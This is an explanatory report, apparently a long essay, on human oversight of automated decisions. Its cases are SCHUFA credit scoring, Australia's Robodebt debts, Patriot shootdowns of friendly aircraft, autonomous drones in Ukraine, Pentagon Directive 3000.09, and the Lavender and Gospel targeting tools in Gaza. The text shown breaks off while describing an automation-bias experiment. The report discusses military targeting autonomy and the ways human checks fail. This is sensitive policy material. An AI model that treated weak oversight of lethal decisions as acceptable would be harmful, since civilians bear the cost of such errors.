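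In late 2025, more than seven years after the bank refused the loan, the Wiesbaden court applied both rulings to the original case. As PPC Land reported, SCHUFA had to explain why this applicant's data had produced a score of 85.96 per cent, with the factors ranked by their influence. It did not have to publish its formula.

Proving that a lender drew strongly on a score can be difficult because the bank holds the evidence. A German ruling summarised in Gesetze Bayern's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made this easier to prove when it ruled on claims by four people who wanted SCHUFA to reveal more about their scores. They have to show that the score was decisive, but dpa-AFX's *Auskunft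 über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court will presume this if SCHUFA sent a score to a company and a refusal followed at about the same time.

The court nevertheless overturned the judgments in their favour because the lower court had not examined whether the scores had harmed them. A new German law, in force since 20 November 2026, requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the person was disadvantaged, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

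### The SCHUFA test applied to a target

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case extends beyond credit. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has stated the same test for profiling in general. Soon after the 2023 judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for someone else (DataGuidance, *Hamburg*).

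Article 22 does not govern attacks in war, and no court has applied the SCHUFA test to one. Suppose, only as a comparison, that a program ranks the warehouse by the river first and an officer with three minutes per target approves nearly everything it recommends. By the Court's reasoning, the ranking would already be the decision, despite the officer's signature. The legal safeguards would then have to apply to the ranking, and the people who built and configured the program could not avoid questions by saying that the officer decided. The obvious case for this comparison is the reported very brief human approval of targets in Gaza.

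However, a 98 per cent approval rate could mean either that officers do not check the recommendations or that analysts have already removed the bad ones. An armed force could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. The SCHUFA test does not make this distinction, because it measures how strongly the score influences the outcome, and a lender may draw strongly on a score because it predicts well.

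The right to an explanation would also have to work differently in war. A loan applicant can ask for reasons and contest the refusal, but nobody can warn the people in a warehouse that a program has ranked it first and ask for their response. The explanation would have to go to the officer before the strike and to investigators after it. The Court's idea of explaining how different data would have changed the result could help the officer. If the warehouse would have dropped to fortieth place without one uncertain phone link, the officer would know to check that link.

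A score of 85.96 per cent was too low for a loan of 5,000 euros, while the imagined warehouse had a confidence score of 85 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but a bank that turns down a customer at 85.96 per cent has at least decided how much risk it will accept.

### Robodebt: a simple formula applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Australia pays welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office has annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records, going back to the financial year 2010–11, to find people it might have overpaid. When the department lacked fortnightly figures, it relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a longer period.

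For example, a worker might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and earn nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work and reports her income correctly. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight across all 26 fortnights.

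| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim made | A$150 |

Averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The department would therefore demand A$5,850 that she did not owe. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

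Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady all year or if the variation does not affect the person's entitlement. The people most likely to need benefits for part of a year were therefore among the most likely to receive a false debt. An expert who analysed the method for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

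The New Daily (2023) reported that Robodebt wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Many of them received demands from debt collectors. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the lower tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging many times while the scheme was running. Those decisions affected only the debts of the people who had appealed, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. The scheme ended only after a 2019 challenge in the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful.

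A right to contest a decision is therefore a weak safeguard when the same error affects hundreds of thousands of people. Most of them will not appeal, and an agency can lose to the few who do and keep using the system. Somebody has to be able to suspend the whole system, as Knight's staff should have been able to disconnect the router.

### Who knew about Robodebt

In August 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its final report, in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

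The Commission found that officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. Early in 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed, and did not make clear that the scheme would rely on averaging.

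The Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It also rejected part of his evidence as untrue. Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, has rejected the findings against him. The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and it did not accept that her silence was an oversight. Both findings were among the most prominent in the press. The Goulburn Post also reported that the Commission had recommended referring several unnamed people for criminal prosecution or civil action.

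The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison and Campbell. A referral does not itself establish wrongdoing, and in its March 2026 report the anti-corruption commission assessed each person's conduct separately against the legal definition of corruption.

Robodebt's formula was simple enough that anyone who worked through an example like the one above could see the error. The department continued the scheme despite legal advice and a series of tribunal decisions against it. Software let the department repeat the error on a huge scale without having each file checked by an official, who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

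The state has paid most of the cost of Robodebt. Under the 2020 settlement, it agreed to repay more than A$720 million that it had unlawfully collected, drop demands for another A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. It also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. Most of the total of about A$1.2 billion was money that the government had no right to. The compensation came to about A$280 for each of the 400,000 people covered.

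The inquiry then uncovered new evidence about what officials knew, and the claimants reopened the case. In 2025 the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier amount. Without an inquiry that could demand internal documents and question ministers, the victims would probably have received only the first settlement.

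### What the EU's AI Act adds, and what it leaves out

The market access rule and Article 22 apply to software of any kind, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits or has to repay them.

Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

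This goes further than asking for a human in the loop, because it describes what the human must be able to do. But it sets no minimum time for reviewing an output, so a loan officer who reviews forty applications an hour might satisfy its wording.

The Act would also not have covered much of what went wrong at Knight and in Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which describes both Knight's router and Robodebt's income averaging. Such software can still do more damage than a sophisticated model. Stock trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either.

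The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Many of them, including those for credit scoring and benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a European who is refused a loan because of a score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

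Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. If a police force adopts an image-recognition program built for an army, the Act covers the police use but not the army's. The main reasons given in the preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. International law obliges commanders to take precautions before an attack, but it doesn't require a yearly certificate like the chief executive's or give survivors of a strike a right to an explanation of the software's output.

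## Weapons that attack without a further human decision: Patriot missiles and Ukrainian drones

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed the three people on board. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks the objects the radar detects, classifies them and, in automatic mode, fires without a command from the crew.

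### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 am on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery.

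The software had chosen that symbol by comparing the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics with a list of criteria. These criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

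One criterion was the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The battery could send the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had tested the equipment successfully before take-off, and not every failure of this kind showed in the cockpit.

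The crew had about one minute to decide. The control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains, so the crew saw a missile icon but not the evidence behind it. They also knew that the object had not answered the IFF signal, but this was poor confirmation because the missing answer was one of the reasons for the icon. Headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the crew could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the US. They fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

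A human was in the loop and could have held fire. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. According to an army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a July 2003 Government Executive article, operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

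In April a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not explain how the system could mistake a piloted aircraft for a ballistic missile or specify whether the battery was in automatic mode.

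### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The board still judged Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board was confident that they had stopped eight and thought they had probably stopped the ninth. The two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of all Patriot engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

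The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly and that the air defence systems shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions of this war. The design would suit a heavy missile attack, in which nearly everything approaching is hostile, but in Iraq the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

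With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile. It would show 41 friendly aircraft as missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about four in five missile symbols would be wrong. With one mistake in 10,000 flights, nearly a third would still be wrong. The board made the same point when it noted that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill someone.

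It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That is sensible, but the crew that fired on the Tornado already had control. They had only one source of information and were not in the habit of doubting it.

### Who was held responsible

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement, but that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from being misclassified. The eight contributory factors it listed also included the software's criteria, the crew's training, the Tornado's faulty equipment and the planning of its route. When he released the summary, the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin 2004). Neither the British nor the American summary names an individual at fault.

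Both bodies investigated causes and mostly recommended fixes. The head of RAF Strike Command, for instance, wanted an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The rules on distinction and precautions also gave no way to hold anyone responsible, because they protect civilians and the Tornado was a military aircraft. If the same symbol had stood for an airliner, a court could have asked whether a decision made in one minute from one screen met the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

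People had some control over the machine, even though this looks like an accountability gap. They chose the broad criteria, wrote the rules of engagement and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Some of them knew about part of the problem. Mode 4 had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot had no rule like the one that made Knight Capital answerable in advance for its router, whoever made the mistake. Responsibility was therefore spread across so many offices that none of them had to answer for the whole.

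### Drones that steer themselves to the target

Patriot automates its decisions because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. In Ukraine, the loss of radio links to drones has been a stronger reason to automate. The pilot needs a continuous link to see through the drone's camera and steer. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and that a single small attack drone can occupy three to six people.

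The drone's link to its operator tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when jamming from near the target is strongest and the ground may block the signal as the drone descends. By then the operator has usually found the target, so the drone only has to keep flying towards it.

With image lock, the operator marks the target in the video while the link still works, for example by placing a box around a vehicle. A small computer on the drone stores the image inside the box. Many times a second, it searches a new frame near the target's last position for the patch that matches best, measures how far that patch is from the aiming point, and steers to reduce the difference. This needs no radio signal. Because the vehicle looks larger and different as the drone approaches, the software also has to keep updating the stored image. If a tree briefly hides the vehicle, the update may include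 the tree, and the drone may then follow the tree.

Simple image lock follows a pattern in the image without identifying the object. It would track a baker's van just as well as a rocket lorry, so the operator has to distinguish military targets from civilian ones when choosing what to attack.

Many drones in the war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reported in November 2026. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the link to the operator is down and somebody runs out of a house towards the target vehicle, the operator cannot call off the attack. The duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change still exists, but nobody can carry it out, so before handing control to the software, the operator has to consider what might happen in those 18 seconds.

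### Drones that choose their own targets

Choosing a target takes different software, trained on many labelled images to recognise a tank or a soldier. CSIS describes this automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. The software is decision support if it highlights a vehicle and the operator decides whether to attack, but a drone that attacks whatever the software recognises is an autonomous weapon.

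The public evidence for the second use is thinner and partly contradictory. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous and says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but it also says in the same paper that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". These claims can be reconciled, because by end-to-end autonomy CSIS means a drone that receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A drone that cannot do all of this could still select and attack a target by itself, which is enough to make it an autonomous weapon. CSIS does not say how many such attacks have taken place.

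The technology is also used in Sudan. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties there in the first half of 2026.

Ukrainian manufacturers have practical reasons to keep a person in the final decision. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He also said that the operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the paper said the same of its own practice. With image lock, though, the operator may have to give that command several hundred metres before impact.

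The confidence scores that software produces can also be wrong. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Under the earlier formula, a strike with a true 90 per cent chance of correct identification could be worthwhile on average as long as a mistake did less than nine times as much harm as a success did good. At 25 per cent, a mistake would have to do less than a third as much harm as a success did good.

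Matviyuk does not object to autonomy in principle. His company is working on drones that rely less on their operators, and he thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. His first reason for keeping the operator will weaken as recognition improves. The concern for civilians will last longer, because a program that recognises every lorry must still determine whether a particular lorry is a lawful target.

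### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so national policies set many of the rules. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Neither version requires a human in the loop, although the directive is widely believed to do so. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the directive contained no such requirement and never used the phrase.

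The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it calls for, and the level can differ from one weapon to another. For a missile defence system, the main judgement may be the decision to switch it on. The directive is more specific about equipment and training, requiring that trained operators be able to readily understand the controls, see the state of the system, and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

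The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. The 2012 text, which FAS quotes, defined an autonomous weapon as one that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The revision dropped the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, but an operator must select the individual targets or a specific group of them. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets by itself, but is designed so that a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, which is hard to achieve in practice. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that its commander can switch off,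 and argues that supervised and fully autonomous weapons differ in degree, because people react so much more slowly than the machine.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces start using it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon stays within the intended time and area and, if it can't, stops or asks the operator, and that tests have been realistic. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

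The directive's exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers. They also cover supervised weapons that target objects rather than people, if they are defending a deployed drone, or defending a base or a crewed vehicle or ship from attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

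It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense reported that the directive's 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. DefenseScoop asked which weapons were under review, and officials repeatedly declined to say (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

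### Applying the directive to Patriot and the drones

The directive did not exist in 2003 and does not bind Ukraine. Suppose, though, that the US military wanted to introduce both weapons today.

| Weapon | Who selects the individual target | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, if it had only a manual mode | The operator, relying on the software's classification | Semi-autonomous | No |
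| Patriot with an automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | The software, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under the exemption for defending bases |
| Drone with image lock | The operator, before the last stretch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to attack any tank in an area | The software | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before use |

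The Patriot exemption depends on the intended target. A missile is an object, so software that intercepts missiles can avoid the review, even though its most serious known failure in Iraq was mistaking crewed aircraft for missiles. A force that meant to use the automatic mode against crewed aircraft would find the exemption much harder to claim. Either way, the directive would require tests in realistic conditions, which for Iraq would have meant testing among many friendly aircraft, some with broken IFF equipment.

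The drone with image lock is exempt from senior review because the directive treats it like other "fire and forget" weapons, which a person aims and which then guide themselves to the target. This is reasonable as long as the drone holds its lock, but a small software update could make review necessary. For example, an update might make a drone that loses its target behind a barn attack the nearest vehicle that looks similar. No operator would have selected that vehicle, so the drone would now have an autonomous mode, and its developers would need approval for the update, which they might see as only a repair.

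The categories depend on whether a person selected the target, not on how well they did it. Under the directive, the crew that shot down the Tornado did select it, but they had one minute to decide, based on a single icon that they had been trained to trust.

### What changed in 2026

President Trump's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a deadline of 3 September for another revision of the directive and required a review every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December.

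The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems that the US had introduced in haste, and that allies might respond by restricting American access to their bases and airspace. His concern is fair, since Patriot killed two British airmen even without enemy manipulation.

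Congress has so far enacted little. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, covers a provision on notification of waivers under the directive. The provision also added legal reviews to an existing section on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

A Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go much further. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would write the senior review into law and describe what human judgement requires, including a way to stop the weapon, manual control if something fails, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. Investigators of a shootdown would probably find the targeting records more useful than another definition. The House version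 is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

By mid-November, the House had passed its bill, the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

An October audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, suggests that existing guidance has limited effect. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled only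 three of its ten posts. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which carries less weight than a directive.

### Legal reviews of weapons that learn

Lawyers have to examine a new weapon as well. Each state that is party to Additional Protocol I carries out its own review under Article 36, which does not require it to publish the result. The US is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon that goes through senior review has a preliminary legal review before development and a further legal review before use.

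The lawyers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For an ordinary bomb, they can rely on measurements of its accuracy and blast, which stay much the same from one war to the next. They depend heavily on test results when a system has learned to recognise targets, because there is no complete set of written rules for them to read.

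To be 95 per cent confident that a classifier makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Patriot's criteria were fixed rules rather than learned ones, and they still failed because their designers had prepared for missiles from all over the world instead of for conditions over Kuwait. A learned system can depend on its surroundings in ways that are harder to spot, such as the season in which the tanks were photographed.

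When an enemy changes its camouflage, the developers retrain the software, and the lawyers have to decide whether it is still the weapon they approved. The directive requires new tests after changes, but it also requires AI that developers can quickly reprogram with new data. If the 3,000 trials took two months and the developers updated the software every month, each version would be out of date before its tests were finished. The lawyers could approve limits in advance, such as the types of target and terrain, and review an update only if it goes beyond them. This works only if somebody keeps checking that the software performs well enough within those limits.

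More now depends on these reviews, because the Pentagon has demanded since January 2026 that suppliers let it put their AI models to "any lawful use". To speed up some of them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lawyers in September to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable when soldiers are under attack from drones. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a gun that fires nets, but it is enough for software that learned to tell enemy drones from friendly ones only if the test results are already in the file and cover the place where soldiers will use it.

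## Target recommendation in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Under the American directive, software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two such tools in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Both sides of the dispute about these tools agree that a person approves the targets, but they disagree about how much that person checks.

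### How the two systems reportedly work

Much of the public information about the Gospel comes from the IDF and from an investigation titled *‘A mass assassination factory’*. +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call in November 2023. Its seven sources, all current or former members of Israeli intelligence, described a system that sifts huge amounts of data and recommends targets, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it.

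The IDF openly acknowledges that it now produces targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 a day in the 2014 war. Software only partly explains the increase. By the IDF's count, half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had planned such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

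Lavender became public in April 2024, when +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, looked for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests what it might look for, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

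Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names, most of them suspected junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

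One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to tell from the voice whether the person was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice meant the software had made a mistake. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

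The officers also said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

### Which parts are documented

Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts in the Lavender investigation, which names none of its sources. The IDF rejects the investigation's central claims. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the IDF used no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion from the Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike.

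| Claim | Who supports it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel helps produce targets much faster | IDF statements and a former chief of staff, on the record | Agrees, but says analysts identify the targets |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| A sample check found 90 per cent accuracy | Anonymous officers | Says the tools can never be the sole basis for a target, however accurate |
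| Officers checked only that the person was a man, in about 20 seconds | Anonymous officers; the figure comes from one of them | Says analysts must verify each target independently |
| The army set a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths per junior militant | Anonymous officers | Says it assesses each strike individually |

Footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, obtained by +972 Magazine, is harder for the IDF to dismiss. In it, the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He was talking about the 2021 fighting, and the quoted passages do not name Lavender, but they are difficult to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it has no system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist.

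The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and that everyone on them went into the tracking software some weeks after that. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked at the peak, not the number attacked. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

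Later work has not settled whether decisions took only 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But a 2025 legal article cites the same investigation to support the claim that officers checked only the target's sex. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the press accounts with the official one, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

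### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

If officers had checked 37,000 people for 20 seconds each, the work would have taken about 206 hours. Ten officers working ten hours a day could have finished in about two days. At an hour per person, they would have needed just over a year.

If "90 per cent accurate" means that nine out of ten people on the list were militants, then about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The phrase can also mean the share of all militants that the software finds, or the share of all people it classifies correctly, and these figures can be very different.

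In a hypothetical population of a million adults, 3 per cent, or 30,000, are fighters. Software that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about 26 per cent of the people on its list would be civilians. As with Patriot's false alarms, a low error rate produces many mistakes when applied to a very large number, here 970,000 people. The table compares this with two other meanings of "90 per cent", keeping the number of fighters caught the same.

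| What "90 per cent" describes | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten people on the list are fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| The software catches nine in ten fighters, and wrongly flags 1% of civilians | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| The software is right about nine in ten fighters and nine in ten civilians | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

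The share of answers that are correct is even less informative, because software that flagged nobody would be correct for 97 per cent of this population.

According to +972 Magazine, the staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already selected, so the reported figure is the measure in the first row. Of these measures, it is the most useful to someone about to approve a strike, but it is subject to sampling error. With a sample of 300, for example, the true figure could be anywhere between about 87 and 93 per cent. The result also applies only to the threshold the staff tested. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and the proportion of mistakes among them was probably higher.

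The check of the sample also measured links to Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. The staff who checked the sample may therefore have had little independent information to check it against.

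### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A human check protects civilians only if the person notices when the software is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had only ten or seven seconds to look at it.

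In most of these rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, either extensively trained and tested or still in training. The researchers randomly varied whether it was right. The control rounds had no recommendation.

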